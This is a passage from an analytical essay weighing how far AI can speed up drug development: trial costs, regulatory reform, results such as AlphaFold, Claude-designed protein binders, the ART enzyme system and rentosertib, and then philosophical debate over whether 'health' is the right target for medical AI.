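Companies have nevertheless largely abandoned it. Only two drug candidates remained in late-stage development when Teslo wrote in February 2026. She blames the cost of trials. The outcome that matters to patients is broken bones, which are infrequent even among women at high risk. A trial needs enough fractures to distinguish a real difference from chance, which typically means following 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

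This is good evidence that a high success rate doesn't make trials short. It is weaker evidence that long trials drove companies away, because osteoporosis patients already have effective drugs. A new drug has to beat them, which is the first of Scannell's causes of Eroom's law.

A recent rule change may help distinguish between the two explanations. On 19 December, the FDA (2025) accepted hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials*, companies can now use the change in density after 24 months to show that a drug works. If companies return to the field over the next few years, that would support Teslo's explanation.

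The change took twelve years of work, and cleverer analysis would have removed only part of the delay. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* attributes the delay to trial data scattered among companies, companies' weak incentives to pay for a measure that every competitor could use, and a cumbersome approval process. The new measure has critics. RheumNow reports that the supporting analysis left out a trial of fluoride, which increased bone density in the spine but also increased fractures.

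Weak incentives can stop a drug even after successful trials, and Javorsky gives antibiotics as an example. Doctors hold back a new antibiotic so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, and patients take it only for a short time, so it earns little. Some companies with good trial results have found that seeking approval isn't worth the cost.

### Would large effects make trials short?

Amodei's strongest reply is that a drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial. To check this with the osteoporosis case, suppose 1% of untreated patients have a fracture each year. By a standard formula, a trial of a drug that prevents 30% of fractures has to record about 330 fractures, which means following about 13,000 people for three years. If the drug prevented 70%, the trial would need only about 29 fractures, which would mean following 1,500 people for three years or 4,500 for one year.

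Large effects would therefore make trials much cheaper, and could make some of them shorter. But following more people for less time can't reveal a harm that takes three years to appear, or whether the benefit lasts. This matters a lot for bone, because the spongy inner bone takes about five years to renew and the hard outer bone about ten, according to RheumNow. For drugs that slow ageing, the wait could be decades.

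Amodei's other example, the COVID vaccines, benefited from conditions that few diseases share. Javorsky points out that people show COVID symptoms within seven to ten days of exposure, so trials produce results quickly, whereas cancer trials often take five or six years. Scientists had also worked on mRNA technology for more than a decade beforehand.

### The argument over drug approval

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei accepts that better drugs alone would not be enough. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, partly, he argues, because regulators assume that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe. He expects AI to "jam or overload this system" unless it is reformed.

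He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of some experiments. An AI model might predict how a drug moves through the body, which dose to use, or whether the drug is toxic, which could make tests on several animal species unnecessary. Synthetic control arms, which use existing data to estimate how untreated patients would have fared, would let trials recruit fewer people. He also wants AI to help develop surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and degenerative brain disease, and he wants regulators to create faster routes for treatments that work very well "out of the blue".

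The FDA had already moved in this direction. Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary (2026) defended its shift from two main trials to one, arguing that a second trial made most sense when companies might be testing inert substances and couldn't see a drug's effects on the body's chemistry. RAPS's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trial* quotes them as expecting a surge in drug development, and reports former FDA officials' concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) describes an FDA framework for very rare diseases under which a dramatic effect and a clear biological explanation may be enough, even in a small group without a randomised comparison.

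The risk depends on how many of the candidates work. A useless drug passes a typical trial by luck about once in 40 attempts, and passes two about once in 1,600. Suppose 100 drugs reach their final trial, 30 work, and the trial detects nine in ten of those. If the FDA required only one trial, it would approve 27 good drugs and about two useless ones, so roughly 6% of approvals would be mistakes. If 80 of the 100 worked, the figure would be under 1%. Teslo's two variables are therefore less separate than she suggests, because a regulator with good reason to expect success can safely ask for less proof.

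The regulator still has to know that 80 of the 100 work, and an AI company's confidence can't establish that. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that a model's prediction, however sophisticated, is not evidence that a drug helps patients. It also accepts that the FDA can't force every AI-generated medicine through an old template. A record of correct predictions would be a reasonable basis for lighter rules, but building that record requires trials under the current rules.

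Teslo would start with early trials. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most of them and the company then notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a study. In the United States, the FDA generally has to review them as well. People in the industry told Teslo informally that Australian trials start giving patients the drug about twice as fast. Her proposal and Amodei's are mostly compatible. He wants regulators to require fewer experiments, while she wants more small ones, sooner, partly because AI needs the data. Both want better surrogate endpoints. Transformer notes that AI could help validate the markers that make trials faster, but it would have to learn from trials that run at today's speed.

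New uses for approved drugs avoid much of the regulatory delay. Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA* (2025) gives the example of dexamethasone, an old drug that doctors began prescribing for COVID within hours of a trial showing that it worked. They still had to wait for the trial, even though they didn't need a new approval.

### What would settle the dispute

The most informative test would be for AI developers to publish predictions before trials begin, including the size of each drug's effect and any harms. If the predictions proved accurate even for diseases with poor animal models, such as Alzheimer's, Scannell's main objection would be much weaker. Regulators would also have reason to drop some of the experiments on Amodei's list.

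Success rates alone wouldn't settle whether Teslo or Amodei is right about the pace, since osteoporosis combined a high success rate with very slow trials. Researchers would also need to record how many rounds of experiments each project took and how much of its time was spent waiting. Teslo would be right if AI-designed drugs succeeded far more often but still took seven or eight years to get through trials and approval. Amodei would be right if that time fell to two or three years across several chronic diseases, without a rise in the number of drugs later found to be useless or harmful.

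## What AI has achieved in biology so far

AI has done best in biology with single molecules, where a laboratory can check the results within weeks. Its results for whole cells are weaker, and no drug discovered by AI has reached the market. This record doesn't settle the dispute over how quickly AI can advance biology, because most of the AI is only a few years old and a new drug takes 8.5 years on average to reach approval. The individual results do show which parts of the work AI has shortened.

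### Protein shapes

A protein is a long chain of units called amino acids. The shape the chain folds into largely determines what the protein can attach to. Working out one shape by experiment could take a doctoral student years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest whose organisers keep newly measured structures secret until entrants have submitted their predictions. Many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all human proteins.

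Predicting protein structures suited AI because there was a large store of measured structures to learn from, the answer was always a three-dimensional shape, and biologists already had ways to check it. Transformer points out that a cure for cancer, by contrast, could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell therapy. Knowing every protein's shape would also leave most questions about cancer open. For example, tumours release proteins into the blood that prepare other organs for the cancer to spread there, and the shapes of these proteins don't show how to stop it.

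AlphaFold is still good evidence for Amodei's view that intelligence can sometimes replace slow experiments. For many proteins, a few minutes of computing now replaces months of laboratory work.

Later programs also predict how molecules fit together. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, does this for proteins with DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules. Isomorphic Labs, a company that Hassabis founded within Google's parent Alphabet in 2021, has built a system that estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). In February 2026 the company reported more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of how molecules fit into unfamiliar proteins. Such predictions help chemists decide which molecules to make. They help less with the problem Scannell describes, because a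 molecule can fit its target perfectly and still fail if blocking that target does nothing for the disease.

### Designed proteins

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes a test of whether the company's Claude models could design small proteins, called minibinders, that attach to a given target. The researchers gave Claude a very long prompt, research papers and computing time, but no scientific guidance after that. Claude chose where on each target to attach, ran specialist design programs that other scientists had built, refined the candidates and picked which ones to test.

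Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs against 15 targets. They found that 354 designs attached to their targets, including at least one for each of 14 targets. When the models worked on many targets at once for 48 hours, 22.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's designs and 26.7% of Claude Mythos Preview's attached. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10–15%.

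Results varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. None of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface offers little to hold on to, clearly worked. Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, the inflammation protein that the drug Humira blocks, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and the company doesn't know why. 40% of Mythos Preview's designs for another protein, RBX1, attached to it, compared with 3.7% of the entries in a design competition. That comparison probably overstates Claude's advantage, since competition entrants vary in skill. Most of the 15 targets were also standard test cases with a large literature.

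A higher success rate saves more money than time. If 12.5% of designs work, a laboratory has to test 23 of them for a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming each design has the same independent chance. If 26.7% work, it has to test only 10. But a laboratory can test either number in one batch, so the tests take weeks in both cases. Most of the time saved is in the design stage, which used to take a specialist weeks or months per target and took Claude a day or two.

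Anthropic reported only whether the proteins attached to their targets. Nobody yet knows whether any of the 354 would change what its target does in a living cell. Minibinders are not a standard type of drug, and the company calls a tight binder just the first step towards a drug.

An October follow-up, Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), reported a success rate below the usual rate that Anthropic gave in August. An internal Claude model worked from one prompt and four follow-up messages, and laboratories tested 211 of its designs. Of these, 17, or 8%, met the criteria for binding, across four of five toxins, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identifies 17 Scorpion Toxin Binders From Claude Designs* (2026) reports. None has yet been shown to neutralise venom. The lower rate suggests that the August figures are a poor guide to how Claude would do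 on a new problem.

Designing a whole genome is harder still, but AI has written complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert called this an impressive proof of principle but noted that only around 5% of the designs worked. Half of the working phages had acquired mutations, which suggests natural evolution helped correct the designs.

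AI can also remove delays that have little to do with biology. In August Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files from a routine check of a chemical's identity and purity. It finished both analyses within 25 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement. Its staff spend only about two minutes of hands-on work on each spectrum of this kind, so most of the four days was presumably spent waiting for someone to start. Removing many such waits could speed up a project noticeably, even if cells grew no faster.

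### An enzyme system with no known function

Claude had a precise goal in the protein tests. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the result of a much more open-ended search, which is more directly relevant to Amodei's argument that talented researchers could have found important tools sooner.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues tested whether Claude could notice unexpected kinds of oddities when searching through reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists already use as tools. DNA databases contain billions of protein sequences, far more than people can read. Conventional search programs miss these oddities because they sort sequences by features that researchers choose in advance.

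*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists asked AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. The agents ran 949 sessions over 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. They collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to the scientists. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".

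The scientists named the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The row resembles the one in CRISPR, which stores the guides that direct CRISPR's enzymes to their targets. Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the row produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In existing data from one phage, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus probably uses them. The team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nothing yet suggests that ART can edit genes in practice.

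Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had already found the same patterns. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he kept drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. He told CNN that the two results are "essentially the same finding". He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that earlier science and human direction contributed more than the word "autonomous" implies. His work is unpublished, so outsiders can't compare his results with Claude's.

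Other scientists also questioned how much Claude did alone. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed. He thinks it is a real change that an agent could take a broad instruction and judge for itself what mattered in the data, but he added that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

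If Mestre is right, a human researcher had already noticed ART, so finding it didn't require more than human intelligence. Even so, the agents did in less than a day a search that would take a person far longer, and they could repeat it for other enzymes. It is less clear how much sooner this would lead to a useful tool. ART is now where CRISPR was in the two decades before anyone knew what its repeats did, although laboratory methods are much better today.

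### Predicting how cells behave

An accurate simulated cell would remove some of the waiting that Javorsky and McCarty describe. Several groups have trained "virtual cell" models on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells. The models are meant to predict how activity across the genome changes when someone switches a gene on or off, or adds a drug.

In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven such models on data from leukaemia cells in which experimenters had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes in pairs. The models learned from all the single-gene results and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The researchers compared these predictions with those of a simple rule that adds the effects of the two single genes. If raising gene A increases a third gene's activity by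 two units and raising gene B increases it by one, the rule predicts that raising both will increase it by three.

None of the models beat the rule, even though the rule ignores interactions between genes and a model that had learned those interactions should have done better. The models also did not consistently beat simple methods at predicting the effect of altering a gene that was never altered in the training data.

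Newer models may do better. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released State, a model trained on more than 100 million experimentally altered cells. The institute reported that State was more than 50% better than earlier methods at telling different alterations apart in large datasets. Many of the tests involved predicting what a known alteration would do in a less familiar type of cell, which is useful but easier than predicting the effect of an alteration nobody has tried.

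The difference from AlphaFold is partly due to data. A protein usually has one main shape, which biologists can measure and store. A cell's response to a change depends on its type, its surroundings and how much time has passed. A training set of 100 million cells can therefore still cover only a small fraction of the possible situations.

### Drugs in patients

*Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, a public tracker, stood at zero on 25 November 2026. Its standard is strict, requiring that AI found both the biological target and the drug, that regulators approved the drug, and that the drug cures the disease. Insulin would fail the last requirement because it keeps people with diabetes alive without curing them. But the tracker also lists no AI-discovered drug with American or European approval for any purpose.

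This is weak evidence against the optimists, because a drug project started when DeepMind released its human protein structures in July 2021 would reach approval around the start of 2030 at the average pace. The drugs now in trials are better evidence.

Rentosertib is the furthest along in clinical testing of the drugs for which AI chose both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs until patients struggle to breathe. In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

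The difference is about 119 millilitres. Combining the published margins of error for the two groups gives a range from roughly −11 to 248 millilitres. The drug may therefore have helped a great deal, but the trial can't rule out that it did nothing. The researchers designed the trial mainly to check safety. Patients most often stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in its Phase III trial had received rentosertib. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals over 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity. An existing drug, nintedanib, slows this decline by about 100 millilitres a year but doesn't stop it. Even a clear success would therefore probably give patients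 another treatment rather than a cure.

**Zasocitinib**, a psoriasis pill from the drug company Takeda, is closer to approval. It beat an approved drug in Phase III, and the FDA should decide on it in the first quarter of 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. According to the tracker, it came from physics-based computer modelling from around 2016, aimed at a target biologists already knew. If it is approved and counted, the first AI drug will have taken about eleven years, longer than the average for all drugs.

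**Moderna's cancer vaccine** is a weaker example because it depends mostly on mRNA technology and decades of work on the immune system. Each patient's vaccine is different. Software compares the DNA of the tumour with that of healthy tissue and uses machine learning to help select up to 34 mutations, which the vaccine teaches the immune system to recognise. In a mid-stage trial of 157 people who had had melanoma removed, adding the vaccine to an existing immunotherapy cut the risk of recurrence or death by 44%, though the margin of error just included no effect. Patients began joining that trial in 2019, long before today's general AI models existed. Transformer called it "a huge stretch" when many people in Silicon Valley cited the vaccine on X in August 2026 as proof that AI was now discovering cancer vaccines.

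**Isomorphic Labs** has the most money and the shortest clinical record. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 17 November that it had raised another $5 billion, bringing its total to $7.7 billion. It reported positive preclinical results for cancer and immune diseases, "setting the stage for clinical entry". The tracker showed no sign that anyone had taken one of its drugs, although the company had aimed to start clinical trials by the end of the year.

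Success rates across many drugs would be better evidence than the result for any single drug. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered molecules that had finished each phase by the end of 2023. They found that 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase I (about 88%) and 4 of 10 in Phase II.

| | All drugs | AI-discovered drugs, to 2023 |
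|---|---|---|
| Pass Phase I | 70% | 88% |
| Pass Phase II | 33% | 40% |
| Pass both | 23% | 35% |

If these rates held, about one and a half times as many of the drugs entering trials would reach Phase III. That would be valuable, but far short of tenfold. The Phase II figure is very uncertain because it is based on only ten drugs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The better Phase I figure makes sense, because that phase mainly tests whether the body tolerates the molecule, and AI has been most successful at designing molecules. Phase II is the first real test of whether the target matters to the disease.

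By July 2025, 117 drugs that AI had helped to develop had entered human trials, according to the tracker. Seven or eight of them would eventually pass all three phases at the ordinary success rate, or about eleven at the rates in the table if the Phase III success rate doesn't improve.

### Ageing

AI-assisted research on ageing has produced some striking results in cultured cells. The best known involves reprogramming, which uses a few proteins to return an adult cell to a state like that of an embryonic stem cell. Shinya Yamanaka discovered a set of four such proteins in 2006, but they work slowly and in only a small share of cells. Full reprogramming would be dangerous in a living body because the cells lose their identity and can form tumours. Researchers therefore hope to stop partway, so that an old liver cell, for example, becomes younger but remains a liver cell.

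In August 2025 OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences reported that a specialised AI model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In one round of tests, more than 30% of the new versions of one of them, SOX2, outperformed the original. Combinations of the best new proteins raised markers of the stem-cell state more than fiftyfold. Treated cells also showed less DNA damage after the researchers exposed them to a toxic drug.

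The fiftyfold figure measures how strongly cells move towards the stem-cell state, not how much younger they become. A protein that pushes cells more strongly towards that state could make it harder to stop partway. The result is good evidence that AI can improve a biological tool, as Amodei expects, but it comes from cells in a dish and doesn't show whether an animal would live longer or stay healthier.

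*The Arising — November 10, 2026*, a doctor's newsletter (Griffin, 2026), reports that rentosertib also shifted patients' ageing clocks. Griffin regards breathing and safety as the decisive tests. A drug that reduces scarring and inflammation in sick lungs could change the molecules that a clock measures without slowing ageing elsewhere in the body.

### Where the time now goes

The further a result is from a single molecule, the smaller the share of the time that AI has saved.

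| Project | Finding or designing it | Testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Protein binders | One or two days | Weeks to show that they attach; effects unknown |
| ART enzyme system | 21.5 hours | Short RNAs confirmed; function unknown |
| Rentosertib | About 18 months, including laboratory work | Nearly five years from the first human dose to the start of Phase III |

Insilico started looking for rentosertib's target in about 2019. If recruitment for Phase III takes a year, the results will arrive in late 2028 at the earliest, about nine years after the project began. Designing the drug instantly would have cut those nine years to seven and a half, a speed-up of only 1.2 times. Faster design alone therefore can't bring about Amodei's compressed century, which would also require far fewer failures or much larger effects.

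Failure in Phase III would be more informative about rentosertib than success. Suppose an optimist gave the drug a 90% chance of success and a sceptic gave it 50%. Success would be less than twice as likely on the optimist's view as on the sceptic's, while failure would be five times as likely on the sceptic's view. The combined Phase II results of AI-discovered drugs could be more informative still. If 18 of the next 30 passed, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because drugs with the usual 33% chance of passing would do that well less than 1% of the time. If only ten passed, AI would appear to have improved the molecules but not the choice of targets.

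Other results could come sooner. Sceptics would have reason to reconsider if a virtual cell model beat simple rules in a blind test on genes and cell types absent from its training data, because that would mean computers could replace some of the slow experiments. They would also have reason to reconsider if Anthropic's agents and scientists worked out ART's function and turned it into a working tool within a year or two, because the same process took biologists 25 years with CRISPR.

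## Health as the target

Rentosertib is a drug for scarred lungs, whereas cell reprogramming might one day rejuvenate a healthy seventy-year-old. On one widely held view, medicine exists to restore and protect health, and AI used in medicine should do only that. This would include treating scarred lungs, but whether it would include rejuvenating the healthy seventy-year-old depends on what counts as a disease.

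### What counts as a disease

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, the philosopher Christopher Boorse (1977) tried to define disease without appealing to what people want. His standard is what each part of the body typically does to help people of the same sex and roughly the same age survive and reproduce. On his account, a person is healthy if every part is ready to do these jobs when needed, at least as efficiently as is typical for that group. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below the typical level. Boorse also counts damage from the environment, so lungs irritated by polluted air are diseased even if everyone breathes the same air.

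The human pancreas typically makes insulin, so failing to make it is a disease, even in a diabetic who feels well on daily injections. No human body makes vitamin C, so being unable to make it isn't a disease, though a diet without it causes one. An unusual trait isn't a disease unless it impairs a function. Red hair is rare but impairs nothing, and a long-distance runner's heart works better than most. How far below average a function must fall to count as a disease is a convention, but Boorse thinks this seldom matters, because most diseases cause deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

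The World Health Organization's 1948 constitution sets a much higher standard. It defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being" and adds that the absence of disease is not enough (*Concepts of Disease and Health*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If a widower's organs all work normally but he is lonely and short of money, he is healthy by Boorse's definition but unhealthy by the WHO's. An AI with the WHO's target would have to work on his friendships and income too, and would never finish the task.

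Kingma (2007), in *What Is It to Be Healthy?*, argues that Boorse can't show his target to be free of value judgements, although it looks more objective, because what counts as healthy depends on the comparison group. If a doctor compared heavy drinkers only with other heavy drinkers, a damaged liver might be typical and would count as healthy. Boorse compares people by age and sex instead, but he needs a reason for allowing those groups and excluding drinkers. The reason can't be that drinking is unhealthy, since health is what he is trying to define. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) gives a practical example, in which doctors diagnosing low bone density in children adjust the comparison group using what they already know about health and disease. An AI could measure every function in the body, but somebody would still have to choose the comparison groups.

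### Reasons to go no further

One argument for stopping at health is that it gives everyone the same goal. Boorse points out that all treatments for disease lead back towards normal function, whereas improvements beyond it lead in different directions. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that their genes allow, so someone has to choose, and doctors have no special knowledge of which life is better. Boorse concludes that people shouldn't call such improvements health, but he doesn't rule out pursuing them.

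Michael Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, goes further and objects to enhancement itself. He worries that the drive to master human nature makes it harder for people to see their talents and their children as gifts. He thinks healing is different because it lets a child's natural capacities flourish. Unfairness can't be the whole problem with enhancement, he argues, because some athletes already have better genes than others, and a government could subsidise height treatment for the poor.

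Sandel expects the loss of this attitude to have practical effects. A basketball coach might one day blame a player for being too short, as he can now for standing in the wrong place. Successful people who see their talents as luck have a reason to share the rewards, and they might feel less obliged to share if they had chosen those talents. But treatment can have some of the same effects. Once parents can prevent a genetic disease, other people may blame them for having a child with it and resent paying for the child's care. Sandel wouldn't give up treatment for that reason, so the spread of blame can't distinguish enhancement from healing.

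Leon Kass (2003), who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, shares Sandel's dislike of mastery but sees a gap in the argument. Nature also gives people smallpox, malaria and cancer, so gratitude for its gifts isn't enough to decide which to accept and which to fight. People also need to know which parts of human nature are good. Kass thinks ageing is one of them, because limited time makes people live more seriously and aspire to more. He asks readers to imagine a world in which everyone stays as vigorous as a thirty-year-old until death. The old would have little reason to make way for the young, and the young would take longer to grow up.

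This argument doesn't explain why the present lifespan is the right one. Kass describes a good life as lasting about three generations, which is 75 years if people have children at 25 and 120 if they have them at 40. He is grateful for the years medicine has already added, although he suspects they have delayed maturity too.

Kass also does not put the limit where health ends. He calls the distinction between therapy and enhancement inadequate for moral analysis, and *Beyond Therapy* (2003), by the President's Council on Bioethics, has a section on the distinction's limitations. He sees little wrong with steroids that help a very weak man become strong enough to train and compete. He is more doubtful about restoring a sixty-year-old's body so that he can keep playing professional ice hockey.

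The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003), in *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, comes closer to defending drawing the line at health, at least for changes made before birth. A doctor who corrects a terrible disease in an embryo can reasonably assume that the future person would agree, whereas parents who select a musical child are following their own preferences. A child pushed into music by upbringing could later argue with the parents and break away, but a child can't reject a genetic choice in the same way. The child also can never design the parents in return. Habermas thinks people can treat one another as moral equals only if no such relationship between them is permanently one-sided.

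Habermas admits that a designed child might say "so what?". His argument also seems to depend mostly on the consent we expect from the child. A child might be just as glad of a better memory as of a repaired heart valve, and loving parents could sincerely expect this. Habermas could reply that people agree far more about extreme evils than about advantages. That is a good reason for caution with traits people disagree about, but a weaker reason to refuse something nearly everyone would welcome. And his argument doesn't apply to adults who change their own bodies.

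Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is mainly about AI and Catholic social teaching. According to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*, the pope also stresses that transhumanist ambitions harm human dignity. The Center describes transhumanism as an ideology that seeks to bypass humanity's biological and moral limits. The pope's objection is close to Kass's defence of finitude and gives Catholics a weightier reason to accept that defence, but it doesn't seem to provide a new test. A vaccine also bypasses a biological limit, so doctors would still need to know which limits matter.

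### Vaccines, height and deafness

A healthy child with no immunity to measles doesn't have a disease. Boorse similarly argues that lacking a mutation that protects against the common cold is not an illness, even though having it would keep people well more often. Vaccination is therefore not treatment, and a doctor who only restored health would have no reason to offer it. Vaccination fits health as the target only because doctors also protect health.

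Once protection against disease counts, however, the target is broad. It would include a genetic change that made people immune to every cancer, although no human has ever had such immunity. Habermas accepts this, and describes stronger immune systems and even longer lives as consistent with a doctor's goals. The target then distinguishes changes by their purpose rather than by whether they produce a normal or a superior body.

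Height is a harder case. Two ten-year-old boys may both be on course to reach 157 centimetres, one because a gland makes too little growth hormone and the other, who is healthy, because his parents are short. Boorse's definition clearly separates them, because only the first boy has a part that works less well than is typical. Boorse gives a similar example of two men who can't lift a heavy weight, one naturally weak and the other a strong man with adrenal disease.

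Some parents of healthy short children ask why this difference should matter, since classmates will treat both boys the same way. Many doctors agreed. Sandel reports that they began treating children with no medical problem, and that by 1996 about 40% of growth hormone prescriptions were for uses the FDA hadn't approved. The FDA later approved the hormone for healthy children whose expected adult height was in the lowest 1%, or under about 160 centimetres for boys and 150 for girls.

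Treatment under a rule like that would never end, because some children will always be in the shortest 1%, however tall they all become. Kass adds that if doctors raised short children to the average, children of average height would become the short ones and could make the same claim. Doctors could avoid this by treating only the boy with the faulty gland, but they would then need more than a definition of disease to justify letting the cause of a boy's shortness decide whether he gets help.

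Deafness raises the opposite problem. It is a disease on Boorse's account because hearing typically helps people survive, but many deaf people who use sign language reject that description. They regard themselves as a linguistic minority, and argue that many of their disadvantages come from schools, workplaces and public services designed for people who can hear. Disability scholars call this the social model, in which society's arrangements turn a bodily impairment into a disability.

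Boorse can accept much of this criticism, because he thinks that calling something a disease is a statement about biology and doesn't imply that anyone should treat it. On his view, short-sightedness is a disease even in a man it keeps out of a war. In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, Boorse (2024) was still replying to the complaint that his theory doesn't require a disease to be harmful. Leaving out harm makes the theory easier to defend but less suitable as a target, because an AI that tried to remove every disease would sometimes remove things people don't want to lose. Doctors can avoid this with adults by treating only those who ask, but then the patient's wishes are part of the target. A deaf baby can't ask, so the parents have to choose.

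A strict version of the target would also rule out some ordinary medicine. Doctors relieve pain in normal childbirth and prescribe contraceptives, some of which stop a healthy woman from ovulating, but neither practice restores a missing function. Someone who wants medicine to go no further than health must either oppose these practices or admit that doctors may sometimes help people for reasons other than health.

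### Ageing

Ageing is the most important hard case. Boorse compares people only with others of their own age, so an eighty-year-old with the weak muscles and stiff arteries typical of that age counts as healthy, unless something in the environment caused the damage. He admits that some medical authors disagree, and calls this mismatch with his account an anomaly that needs more work. He also finds it puzzling that people don't always see old age as a stage with its own standards, as they do childhood.

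Comparing people with their own age group causes another problem if treatments improve quickly. If most eighty-year-olds took a drug that kept their muscles as strong as at fifty, typical strength at eighty would rise. People who hadn't taken it could then count as diseased even though their own bodies hadn't changed. Boorse's theory relies on human biology staying much the same over short periods, but a successful AI might change it quickly.

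Curing cancer would add only about three years to US life expectancy, according to life tables that use cancer's actual share of deaths at each age. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. Suppose an adult's risk of dying doubles every eight years, and half of all forty-year-olds live past 82. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths. If a cure reduced the risk of dying by a fifth at every age, half would live past about 84½, a gain of two and a half years.

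The gain is small because a person saved from cancer at 75 still has the heart, blood vessels and brain of a 75-year-old, and soon dies of something else. The gain is also an average over everyone, including the four-fifths who would never have died of cancer. The people saved by the cure would gain about twelve years each, and a child with leukaemia might gain seventy.

Now suppose a treatment slowed ageing by half from the age of 40. The body would age six months in each calendar year, so the risk of dying would double every sixteen years instead of every eight. The same calculation gives these results:

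| Change | Approximate gain |
|---|---|
| Cure cancer | 2½ years |
| Cure the diseases behind half of all deaths | 8 years |
| Slow ageing by a tenth from age 40 | 3 years |
| Slow ageing by a fifth from age 40 | 7 years |
| Slow ageing by half from age 40 | 27 years |

In this model, slowing ageing by a tenth would add slightly more years than curing every cancer. The extra years would probably be healthier too, since heart disease, dementia and frailty should also come later. An AI that worked only on diseases, and left typical ageing alone, would therefore miss most of the possible gain in lifespan, although the model doesn't show that anyone can make a treatment that slows ageing.

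Supporters of the health target don't have to accept that loss. They can treat a drug that slows ageing like a vaccine, which alters a healthy body to prevent disease. This seems the better reading of "protect", but it means a target that sounded modest would permit one of the largest changes to human life anyone has proposed.

Ageing also divides the people who argue for limits on enhancement. Habermas allows longer lives as a medical goal. Sandel says everyone would welcome a gene therapy that reversed the muscle loss of old age, but he thinks a drug for ordinary age-related memory loss would straddle the line between remedy and enhancement. Kass objects even to preserving youthful vigour without lengthening life, because he thinks people accept death more easily after a gradual decline.

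### Choosing between diseases

Health is a good enough target for curing diseases such as cystic fibrosis, malaria and leukaemia, however philosophers settle the dispute over comparison groups.

An AI with this target would need further instructions to choose between competing treatments. Suppose a health service can pay either to restore hearing to 10,000 people who want it or to give 1,000 cancer patients two more years of life. Both treatments address diseases, and Boorse's definition gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The same conflict can arise within a single patient, when a cancer drug would save her life but leave her infertile. Boorse identifies normal functions by two goals, survival and reproduction, but he doesn't say how to weigh one against the other.

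Boorse accepts that how far to pursue health depends on people's values. Health economists usually compare health outcomes using quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which combine how long people live with a weight for their state of health. To set that weight, they have to estimate how much worse one condition is than another for the person who has it, and they can't do that from measurements of hearing or fertility alone.

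## Welfare as the target

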